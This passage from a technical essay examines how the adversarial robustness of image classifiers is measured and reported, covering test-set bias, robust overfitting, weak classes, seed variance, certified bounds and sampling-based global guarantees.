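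Many papers leave out inputs that the classifier mislabels. This is legitimate, but the result then applies only to correctly labelled inputs. In the experiments with BaVerLy, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 50 of the first 100 test images correctly, and 49 of those were robust. The certification rate was therefore 98% of the correctly labelled images, while the certified accuracy was 49% of all 100. The 98% is also based on only 50 inputs, so even if they were drawn at random, up to 9% of correctly labelled inputs could plausibly be fragile. The first 100 images can be treated as a random sample only if the order of the file is unrelated to difficulty.

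Tuning on the test set is harder to spot, because the network never trains on those inputs. Developers often save a network after every pass through the training data and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Suppose 200 versions all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and their sampling errors are independent. The best version would score about 1.4 percentage points too high on average with 10,000 test images, and about 14 points too high with 100. Successive versions resemble one another, so the real bias is smaller. Choosing the version on a separate validation set avoids this bias, and Prach and Lampert used such a set to choose the learning rates of their networks.

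### How much worse fresh inputs do

The largest known bias comes from testing on the training inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 images. It learned to resist attacks on almost all of its training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. It labelled 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of its failures under attack were on images it could otherwise classify. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and the gap between training and test images was small.

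Schmidt and colleagues attributed the gap to a shortage of data. They studied two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. With suitably chosen noise, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is wrong on at most 1% of new points. Learning one that also resists L∞ changes of a fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the method. But when every coordinate is instead +1 or −1, rounding removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness is easier to learn there.

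In later experiments, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the training data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. They also proved that, if a robust classifier exists, 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough to learn one that is at least 99% robust on average at radius δ/2. For CIFAR-10 images and a radius of 8/255, that is 37 times the number of balls needed to cover every possible image. This is an upper limit, and real images surely need far fewer examples, but learning a robust classifier can still be vastly harder than measuring how robust one is. A few hundred fresh inputs are enough to reveal a failure, even when no feasible amount of training data would fix it.

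The gap between training and test images varies widely in recent studies. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight training methods under the same conditions and found gaps of 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found much larger gaps on CIFAR-10 when they used five methods to train small networks to imitate a larger robust network, the teacher. The gap averaged 53 points with one teacher and 28 with another.

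Much of the difference seems to come from how closely the networks fit their training images. The network with the 2.9-point gap was robust at only about 65% of its training images, while the networks with the 53-point gap were robust at about 96% of theirs. A tester who drew 10,000 training images for the latter would report 96% robustness with a margin of error under half a point, but those networks are robust at only about 42% of new images. The radius also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared L∞ radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that long training reduced robustness on test images more at the larger radii.

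This damage is called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Lee and Chung trace the overfitting to training images that a given type of network can't learn to label robustly. They trained 60 networks of the same type, using six methods, and attacked each one at its peak. All 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a larger type of network, the number was 1,559. If training continues past the peak, the network memorises noise in these images, and an attacker can exploit the memorised noise to attack new images.

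To test this, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images. The network still became robust at nearly all of these images, but with the wrong labels, and its robustness on test images declined just as before. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious harm. The network had therefore learned almost nothing from the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

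Other explanations for robust overfitting remain possible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the usual training objective, which is a poor substitute for the error that matters, and reports that a better objective removes it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on training stability and on how complex a network has to be. None of these rules out a shortage of data, since a network may memorise noise because it has too few useful examples.

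Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor indicator of lost robustness. In Lee and Chung's experiments with standard adversarial training, about 10% of test images were robust when the network's overall robustness peaked but fragile by the end of training. The final network still correctly labelled more than 95% of those images when they were unaltered.

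## What robust accuracy hides

An evaluation on the CIFAR-10 test set produces 10,000 results, one per image, but researchers usually publish only one percentage, the robust accuracy. This is the percentage of images for which the classifier's label is correct and the attack fails.

Robust accuracy scores each image as 0 or 1, which discards the distance to its nearest adversarial example. An image that the classifier mislabels without an attack gets the same 0 as one that it mislabels only under attack. The average of these scores doesn't show which images scored 0.

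### The current best scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. As of April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% with the same attacks and radius in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The leaderboard's best robust accuracy on ImageNet is 59.68% at a radius of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack's L∞ attacks for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

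Accuracy on unaltered images makes it possible to split up the remainder:

| Outcome | CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, leaderboard | ImageNet, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 4.24% | 6.32% | 21.38% |
| Right, but the attack succeeds | 20.79% | 19.97% | 18.94% |
| Right, and the attack fails | 74.97% | 73.71% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 network fails on one test image in four. It gets about 4 in 100 wrong without an attack, and another 21 in 100 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ImageNet network scores 14 points lower because its task is harder and it makes more mistakes without an attack. The attack itself causes slightly fewer additional errors than on CIFAR-10, but the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much.

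### Weak classes

The failures are rarely spread evenly over the classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports results by class for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. The network's robust accuracy was 43.6% overall, 65.7% for cars and 17.6% for cats. Cats were also harder to classify without an attack, but this explains only part of the difference. The network labelled 67.2% of unaltered cat images correctly, and it still labelled about a quarter of those correctly under attack. For cars, the figures were 93.9% and 70%.

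Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared accuracy by class across several network designs and training settings, and found nearly the same strong and weak classes each time. Training on adversarial examples usually widened the differences between classes. They suspect that classifiers do badly on cats because cats look like dogs. A shortage of cat pictures can't be the cause, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class.

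More recent networks show the same pattern. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored each class separately in 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them, and networks with higher overall scores tended to have larger differences between classes. The score is an average of confidence margins, which the paper treats as certified distances. This requires an assumption about how fast the outputs change as the input changes, since confidence alone does not establish robustness. The results are therefore better evidence about which classes have small margins than about exact distances. gRoMA, which uses random noise instead of attacks, also scores each class separately.

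The table below is an invented example with 1,000 test images per class.

| Class | Robust images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 850 | 85% |
| Ship | 820 | 82% |
| Truck | 810 | 81% |
| Horse | 780 | 78% |
| Airplane | 770 | 77% |
| Frog | 750 | 75% |
| Deer | 660 | 66% |
| Bird | 640 | 64% |
| Dog | 620 | 62% |
| Cat | 300 | 30% |
| All | 7,000 | 70% |

A classifier with 70% robust accuracy in every class would have the same overall score as the one in the table, but the two would perform differently if the mix of inputs changed. If 30% of the images were cats and the other classes shared the rest equally, the classifier in the table would drop to 61%, while the even one would stay at 70%. Against an attacker who sends only cats, the classifier in the table would have a robust accuracy of 30%. Benz and colleagues warn that the average "might provide a false sense of robustness"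 for this reason, and give "human" in a self-driving car as an example of a dangerous weak class.

A weak class is even harder to notice when there are more classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so a class with no robustness lowers the average by at most about 0.1 percentage points. RobustBench's standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, or about five per class, which is too few to measure the robustness of a single class.

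Developers can shift robustness between classes. A training method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) considerably raised robust accuracy for cats and deer and slightly lowered it for some of the more robust classes. Someone who saw only the average robust accuracy before and after would miss most of that change.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

A robust accuracy holds for one radius, and a different radius can reverse the order of two classifiers. Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and different training. Converted from error rates, their L∞ results were:

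| Training method | r = 1/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins under two distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best network at a radius of 1/255 but the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. All three radii fall within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so a paper could have reported any one of these columns alone. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one radius.

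They recommend plotting a robustness curve instead. For each radius r, the curve gives the share of inputs from D that have an input within r whose label differs from the true one:

R(r) = Pr over (x, y) from D of [ some x′ within r of x has f(x′) ≠ y ]

At r = 0, the curve gives the ordinary error rate, and at any other radius it gives one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack. In practice, researchers draw the curve from the distances at which an attack succeeds, so the true curve may be higher.

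The robust accuracy curves of two classifiers can cross. Suppose one classifier has a boundary very close to half of the inputs and far from the rest, and another has a boundary 1.5r from every input. At radius r, the first is fragile at half of the inputs and the second at none. At 2r, the first is still fragile at half, but the second is fragile at all of them. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two sets of radii with none in common, there are two classifiers and a distribution such that one classifier has higher robust accuracy at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

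Robust accuracy cannot rise as r grows, so results at two radii bound it at every radius between them. In the table, the adversarially trained network must score between 8% and 32% at 6/255, and the robust-loss network between 27% and 43%. These ranges overlap from 27% to 32%, so either network could score higher at 6/255.

A curve can also show signs that a network was trained with the test in mind. For networks trained at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1. Training may have moved the boundary just past the radius that the developers planned to test. The choice of distance measure can also change how networks rank. Two networks in the study ranked in opposite orders at an L∞ radius of 2/255 and an L2 radius of 0.1, both typical choices.

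### Equal frequency, different severity

In the same table, adversarial training and large margins under two distances are almost level at 8/255, with robust accuracies of 8% and 9%. But the large-margin network fails on 54% of test images within a perturbation of only 1/255, compared with 38% for the adversarially trained network.

Adversarial severity measures how far fragile inputs are, on average, from their nearest adversarial examples, which robust accuracy does not show. Suppose two classifiers label all of 1,000 test images correctly, and each is fragile at 100 of them at a radius of 8/255. For all 100 images, the nearest adversarial example is 7/255 away for the first classifier and 1/255 away for the second. Both have a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. If the attacker can change images by at most 6/255, perhaps because larger changes would be noticeable, the first classifier has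 no failures and the second still has 100.

Severity needs to be reported with frequency because it can stay the same when a classifier improves. If half of the first classifier's 100 fragile images became robust and the other half stayed at 7/255, its severity would not change. A robustness curve contains both figures, so it is usually better to publish the curve.

### Training the same network again

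Robust accuracy is also measured on one trained network, and training again with the same data and settings but a different random seed gives a different network. The seed is a number that sets random choices such as the initial weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much the seed affects robustness certificates.

They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

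| Dataset and L∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points, so it did not show how much their certified shares differed. The largest gap in certified share between two networks was 83 points.

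The MNIST spread is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images. With 100 images, the standard error of a single score is about 5 points. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves, and networks that did well on one half did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the spread at five of the six radii was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is close to what chance would produce with 100 images. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. Le and Cao take this to suggest that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. It may equally mean that the Mars networks differed little.

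Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. The comparison is a reason for caution about small improvements, but it isn't direct evidence that they are due to luck. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the 11 papers study methods meant to improve certified robustness, whose results may vary less. The MNIST radii also lie in a range where the average certified share falls from 82% to 22% as the radius increases by 0.002, so a slight difference in typical certified radius changes a network's score a lot. Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, which can run out of time more often on one network than on another.

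Evidence for a claim about a training method should include results from several seeds, with their mean and standard deviation. If the claim is about one network that someone intends to use, that network's results are the relevant ones. Its certificates remain valid regardless of how networks trained from other seeds performed, but they stop applying when the developer retrains it.

### Consistency without an attacker

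An average can hide unreliability even when nobody is attacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different picture layout.

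The researchers collected six answers to each question. From these they computed accuracy on a single try and a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Small differences between models also became larger on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

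The stricter score depends on how errors are distributed as well as on single-try accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. It did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

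Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the 86% is not an estimate for easy questions in general. On the other hand, three variants are a tiny fraction of the possible rewordings, and nobody searched for the worst one, as an attacker would.

The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers when a task needs several correct answers. If a classifier's robust accuracy is 73.71%, the chance that it is robust on all of four independently drawn images is about 30%.

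### Upper and lower scores

An attack-based score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the test images, so RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any known attack for each network. One network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first for CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for the network it was built from. It would rank fifth by AutoAttack alone but now ranks sixteenth.

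Weaker attacks make robust accuracy less reliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under both AutoAttack and a 100-step gradient attack, using the same 1,000 images and a radius of 4/255. AutoAttack's scores were typically 2 to 6 points lower. One classifier scored 48.4% under the gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so their order reversed. The difference under AutoAttack is only seven images, but RobustBench's own ImageNet scores put the two classifiers in the same order as AutoAttack did.

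*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a demonstration that shows why robust accuracy should be reported with the number of images tested as well as the attack used. On 50 images, one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 58% under a basic attack, and two attacks from AutoAttack lowered this to 54% and then 52%. The network's official score under all four AutoAttack attacks is higher, at 59.53%. More attacks cannot raise a score on the same images, so the increase must come from testing different ones. A score of 52% on 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 points.

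Certified accuracy is the matching lower bound. One older network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has both figures, 32.24% proved and 32.64% under attack, at a radius of 8/255. On a test set of 10,000 images, this gives:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 5,527 |
| Right, but the attack succeeds | 1,209 |
| Right, undecided | 40 |
| Right, and certified | 3,224 |

The true robust accuracy on these images is between 32.24% and 32.64%. For images from D in general, sampling error widens the range to roughly 31.3% to 33.6%, so the 40 undecided images now account for little of the uncertainty.

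Bounds this close are unusual. Mu and Lim note that the gap is often substantial and that few networks improve on both bounds at once. They also point out that ranking networks by the upper bound can be unfair, because a network may have trained on the same kind of attack that tests it. Comparing one network's upper bound with another's lower bound is worse. The leaderboard's best network has an upper bound of 73.71% and no certified lower bound, so its score should read "at most 73.71%". That doesn't prove it is more robust than the network with 32.24% certified accuracy, but it very probably is, given years of attacks on similar networks.

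A complete report gives the four counts from the table above, with the distance, the radius, the attack and the verifier's time limit. If nobody has run a verifier, the certified count is zero and every image on which the attack failed is undecided.

### When the average is enough

A single average is more defensible than these examples may suggest. If the test images are fresh random draws from D, robust accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the classifier labels a new input from D correctly and the attack fails on it, even if some classes are weak or some inputs are a short distance from failure.

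A shared average also makes networks comparable. RobustBench began because it was unclear which methods in more than 3,000 papers on the subject worked and which only looked good under weak attacks. It uses one set of attacks and mostly accepts networks on which those attacks are reliable. This excludes, for example, networks that add randomness to their answers. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at a radius of 8/255. With the images and radius unchanged, the best score has risen from 44.04%, for a network published in 2018, to 73.71%. Researchers could hardly have seen that progress if every paper had chosen its own tests. The comparison is less useful when gaps are small. The top two networks are 0.61 points apart, and a new seed might reverse their order.

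For some decisions, only the average matters. Suppose a company sorts photographs drawn at random from D, an attacker with methods no better than AutoAttack can alter each one within r, and each wrong label costs the company $1. If the classifier's robust accuracy is 70%, the company should expect to lose $300 per 1,000 photographs, whether the failures are all cats or spread evenly across the classes.

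This changes if some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a mislabelled cat costs ten dollars and any other mistake costs one. The classifier in the invented table, which has 30% robust accuracy on cats, then loses $930 per 1,000 photographs, while a classifier with 70% in every class loses $570.

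## Guaranteeing that few inputs in the distribution are fragile

A clean test of 299 random inputs limits q to 1% at one radius, which the tester must choose in advance. Someone who relies on a classifier may not know which radius will matter, and may plan to act only on its confident answers. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, showed how a single random sample of inputs can support a guarantee for every radius and almost every level of classifier confidence at once.

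### How the method works

Confidence here is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label. Most classifiers receive some inputs close to a boundary between labels, and a guarantee that included those would hold only for tiny radii. The two highest scores are equal at a boundary, so confidence there is at most 50%. The method therefore sets aside low-confidence inputs, which removes many of the fragile ones. High confidence doesn't establish robustness, so the method measures how robust the high-confidence inputs are.

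1. The tester chooses three small probabilities. ε limits how common confident but fragile inputs may be, p_min is the smallest share of confident inputs for which the guarantee should hold, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee wrong. (Here ε is a probability, not a radius.)
2. The tester draws s inputs at random from D, where s depends on ε and δ.
3. For each input, the tester records ρ and the classifier's confidence, and plots the pair as a point.
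4. For a radius r and a confidence κ, the tester looks at the region of the plot where ρ is below r and confidence is at least κ. Any point there is a counterexample to the claim that inputs with confidence κ or more are robust at r.
5. If the region is empty, the tester concludes that

Pr over x from D of [ ρ(f, x) < r, given confidence ≥ κ ] < ε / p_min

With probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion holds simultaneously for all r and for all κ that enough inputs reach, so the tester can pick r and κ after seeing the results.

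Suppose a tester has sampled five inputs, far fewer than the method needs:

| Input | Confidence | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.012 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.009 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.020 |

Among the inputs with at least 80% confidence, the smallest ρ is 0.009, so no counterexample exists for κ = 80% at any radius up to 0.009. The largest radius without a counterexample is 0.020 for κ = 95% and 0.004 for κ = 60%.

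The argument uses an ε-net, which for a given family of regions is a finite set of points with at least one point in every region whose probability is ε or more. If the sample is an ε-net for the regions in step 4, any of those regions that contains no sample points has probability below ε. Dividing this bound by p_min gives a bound for confident inputs alone. For example, if fewer than 0.01% of all inputs are confident and fragile, and at least 1% of all inputs are confident, then fewer than 1% of the confident inputs are fragile.

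The tester also has to estimate from the sample how many inputs have a confidence above κ, with a safety margin. With 989,534 sampled inputs and a p_min of 1%, about 13,100 of them (1.3%) must have a confidence above κ. If κ is too high to meet this requirement, the method still limits inputs that are both confident and fragile to a share ε of all inputs, but it doesn't limit their share of the confident inputs.

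A user can also turn the results into a lookup table that gives each new input a radius based on its confidence. In the example above, an input with 85% confidence would get a radius of 0.009. The probability that a new input's ρ is below its assigned radius is less than ε times the number of steps in the table. With ε = 0.0001, the tables in the experiments had 3 to 60 steps, so that probability was at most 0.6%. This guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over inputs drawn from D, not for each input. It also averages over classes. Blohm and colleagues plan to also record the predicted class, which would allow finer guarantees.

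### Why the size of the input drops out

A photograph may have thousands of pixel values, but after step 3 the tester keeps only two numbers for it, and the proof uses only those.

Suppose some region has probability at least ε and the sample of s points misses it. A second sample of the same size should have about εs points in the region, and it has at least half that many with probability at least 1 − e^(−εs/8). Suppose we then pool all 2s points and split them at random into two halves. If the region contains k of the points, the chance that all k fall into the second half is at most 2^(−k), and k is at least εs/2.

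That deals with one region, and there are infinitely many. But two regions that contain the same points from the pool count as one, and each region has only two cut-offs, r and κ. The regions can therefore select at most (2s)² different groups of points. The exponent 2 is the regions' VC dimension, the largest number of points from which they can pick out every possible subset. Altogether, the chance that the sample is not an ε-net is at most

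(2s)² · 2^(−εs/2) / (1 − e^(−εs/8))

This expression does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the design of the network. Those still affect the total running time, because measuring ρ takes longer on a larger network.

### How many inputs the guarantee needs

The method allows half of δ for the ε-net and half for the estimate of how many inputs are confident. Setting the expression above to δ/2 and solving for s gives

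s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · [ ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−εs/8)) ]

Since s appears on both sides, one finds the smallest solution numerically. Blohm and colleagues used two settings, both with δ = 0.01:

| ε | p_min | Limit on fragile inputs among confident ones | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 989,534 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 31,635 |

A tester who fixes one pair (r, κ) in advance needs far fewer inputs. The chance that s random inputs all miss a region of probability 0.0001 is 0.9999^s, which falls to 0.5% at about 53,000 inputs. Covering every pair takes about 19 times as many. In the formula, a single region would need only the ln(2/δ) term, which is 5.3. Covering all the others adds 2 ln(2s), which is 29.0, and makes the bracket 6.5 times larger. The remaining factor of 2.9 is the 2/ln 2 in front of the bracket. It is a by-product of the two-sample proof, so a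 sharper proof might reduce the number of inputs needed.

As a compromise, the tester can list 1,000 pairs in advance and divide the permitted 0.5% among them. About 122,000 inputs are then enough.

With one fixed pair, the tester also doesn't need to run an attack or a verifier on most of the 53,000 inputs. Computing the classifier's confidence takes little time, so the tester can first discard every input below κ. If 1% of inputs reach κ, about 530 remain, and 528 clean results establish with 99.5% confidence that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are fragile. If half of all inputs reach κ, the tester needs only about 1,060 draws to collect 528 confident inputs.

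### Attacks in place of verifiers

Step 3 uses ρ, whose exact value is rarely available. For the larger sample, Blohm and colleagues ran a gradient attack with up to 500 small steps and recorded the distance to the first adversarial example it found. For the smaller sample, they used auto_LiRPA, a fast incomplete verifier, and searched for the largest radius it could certify.

A guarantee based on the verifier's radii also holds for ρ, because those radii never exceed ρ. A guarantee based on the attack's results only bounds how often that attack succeeds within r, and a better attack might succeed on many more inputs. Testing fresh images with the same attack doesn't expose this problem.

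Using a verifier takes time. On a desktop computer, auto_LiRPA needed 8 minutes for 31,635 inputs on an MNIST network with 39,000 parameters and four hours on one with 1.7 million. Blohm and colleagues used only the attack on their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest of which has 9.5 million parameters. A complete verifier running at BaVerLy's speed on one MNIST network, 12 hours per 100 images, would need 158 days to check 31,635 images at a single radius.

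### Did the guarantee hold?

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks and ran 230 trials, each time checking the guarantee on 10,000 test images that had not been used to produce it. In 211 trials, the test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level it covered.

The other 19 violations are 8% of the trials, although δ was 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute many of them to unusual splits of the data and count only 5 violations in 180 trials without those splits. They excluded the splits after seeing the results, so 8% is the fairer figure. But a failed check is weak evidence that a guarantee is false. The highest failure rate among confident images was 1.7%, against a limit of 1%, and at most 9 of the 10,000 test images fell below their assigned radius in any trial with that type of network. Two of the 19 violations also seem to come from an arithmetic error. The check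 for the verifier allowed 10 failures per step of the lookup table, but ε = 0.0025 allows 25 in 10,000 images, and both trials would pass with that limit.

The sampling method is a more serious concern. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, too few to supply 989,534 fresh samples. Blohm and colleagues instead took the 10,000 images held back from training and made about 99 copies of each, adding different random noise to every copy. Copies of the same photograph are not independent samples. Even if all 10,000 originals were robust, they would show only that q is below 0.05%, five times the ε of 0.0001, at 99.5% confidence. Strictly, the guarantee covers noisy copies of those 10,000 photographs, and applying it to new photographs requires a further argument.

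### When inputs come from a different distribution

Blohm and colleagues supply such an argument. Let D′ be the distribution that the tester sampled and D the one that the classifier meets in use. The total variation distance between them, Λ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of inputs. If the tester finds no counterexample in a sample from D′, then

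Pr over x from D of [ ρ(f, x) < r, given confidence ≥ κ ] < (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

Confident and fragile inputs can be more common under D than under D′ by at most Λ, which gives the numerator. Confident inputs can be rarer by at most Λ, which gives the denominator. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is as follows:

| Λ | Limit if p_min = 0.01 | Limit if p_min = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
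| 0.001 | 12.2% | 0.28% |
| 0.005 | none | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | none | 33% |

At a p_min of 0.01, a shift that affects one input in a thousand raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. The increase is this large because there are a tenth as many shifted inputs as confident ones, and in the worst case every shifted input is confident and fragile. If Λ is about 0.005 or more, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A tester who expects some shift should therefore choose a κ low enough that many inputs reach it.

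The harder problem is finding Λ. In the experiments it was probably close to 1. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly black, and random noise almost always changes that, so a simple check can separate the noisy copies from real images almost perfectly. The theorem gives no limit in that case. However, its proof depends only on the distribution of the pairs of ρ and confidence, which noise may hardly change even when it changes every image. That may be why most of the trials succeeded. A tester with enough inputs from actual use could compare the pairs directly, but could also test those inputs without using the theorem.

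### Harmless changes to the data

Older experiments suggest that Λ can matter even when a person would call the two sets of images equivalent. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered whole datasets while keeping every picture recognisable. They pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards 0 and 1 or towards the middle, and blurred the edges of MNIST digits. They then trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version, with an L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

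| Version of the data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, values pulled to the middle | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, values pushed to the extremes | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongly smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |

Ordinary accuracy changed by about two points at most, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 33% to 79%. Changing the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images also altered robust accuracy but barely changed ordinary accuracy, so a different camera setting might have a similar effect.

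Ding and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Let D be uniform over images with d pixel values between 0 and 1. If the true label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, the perfect classifier is fragile only at inputs whose first value is within r of 0.5, which make up a fraction 2r of all inputs. If the label depends on whether the average value exceeds 0.5, the perfect classifier is fragile at a fraction of at least 1 − 1/(4dr²). For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and r = 8/255, these fractions are 6% and at least 91%. Without an attacker, the two tasks are equally easy to get right, because a reversible rearrangement of the inputs turns one into the other.

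The cause of the experimental differences is less clear. The distance between classes does not fully explain them. Pushing pixel values to the extremes moves images of different classes farther apart, which should help, but robustness still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6% when Ding and colleagues rescaled versions of MNIST so that the classes were equally far apart. They also ruled out the explanation that extreme pixel values leave an attacker less room to change the image.

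Since these networks were retrained for each version, the results show how much a training method's robustness figure depends on the dataset. They don't show what happens to one trained network when its inputs change. The 18-point average loss in *OODRobustBench* is better evidence for that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a more recent example, in which a verifier tried to certify 100 correctly classified images against slanting. It certified 76 for slants of up to 0.1, but only 4 for slants of up to 0.2. The verifier was limited to 20 minutes per image, so the network may be robust at some of the other 96.

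### Counting failures under random noise

Other methods add random noise to an input and estimate how often the label changes, instead of searching for the nearest adversarial example. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses the term "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that predictions remain correct under random perturbations. A fragile input can still score well on this measure if adversarial examples fill only a tiny part of the ball around it.

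The case for such a score is that many systems have no attacker. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, have scratched camera lenses and disturbed transmissions in mind, and they intend their score for certifying systems such as aircraft. Their method estimates, for one input x, the probability that random noise of up to r per pixel leads to a wrong label with a confidence above some threshold, such as 60%. Such failures are often too rare to count directly, so RoMA extrapolates:

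1. It creates 1,000 noisy copies of x.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any label other than its label for x.
3. It tests whether these 1,000 values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to a suitable power, and tests again. If the second test fails too, RoMA returns no score.
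5. From the mean and standard deviation, it calculates how much of the bell curve lies below the threshold.

In one example, the recorded values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 96%.

RoMA's scores depend on the values being normally distributed. Fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images met this condition before the transformation. After it, RoMA returned a score for 90% of the images at a radius of 0.04, and the images without a score may differ from the rest. Levy and Katz maintain that the normality test guarantees sound scores, but a test on 1,000 values gives little evidence about rarer events. If one noisy copy in 10,000 behaves quite differently from the others, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such copy.

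RoMA estimated the probability of a confident error, averaged over the test images, at 0.61% for trucks and 2.89% for cats, nearly five times as high. Classifiers are also usually weakest on cats when attacked.

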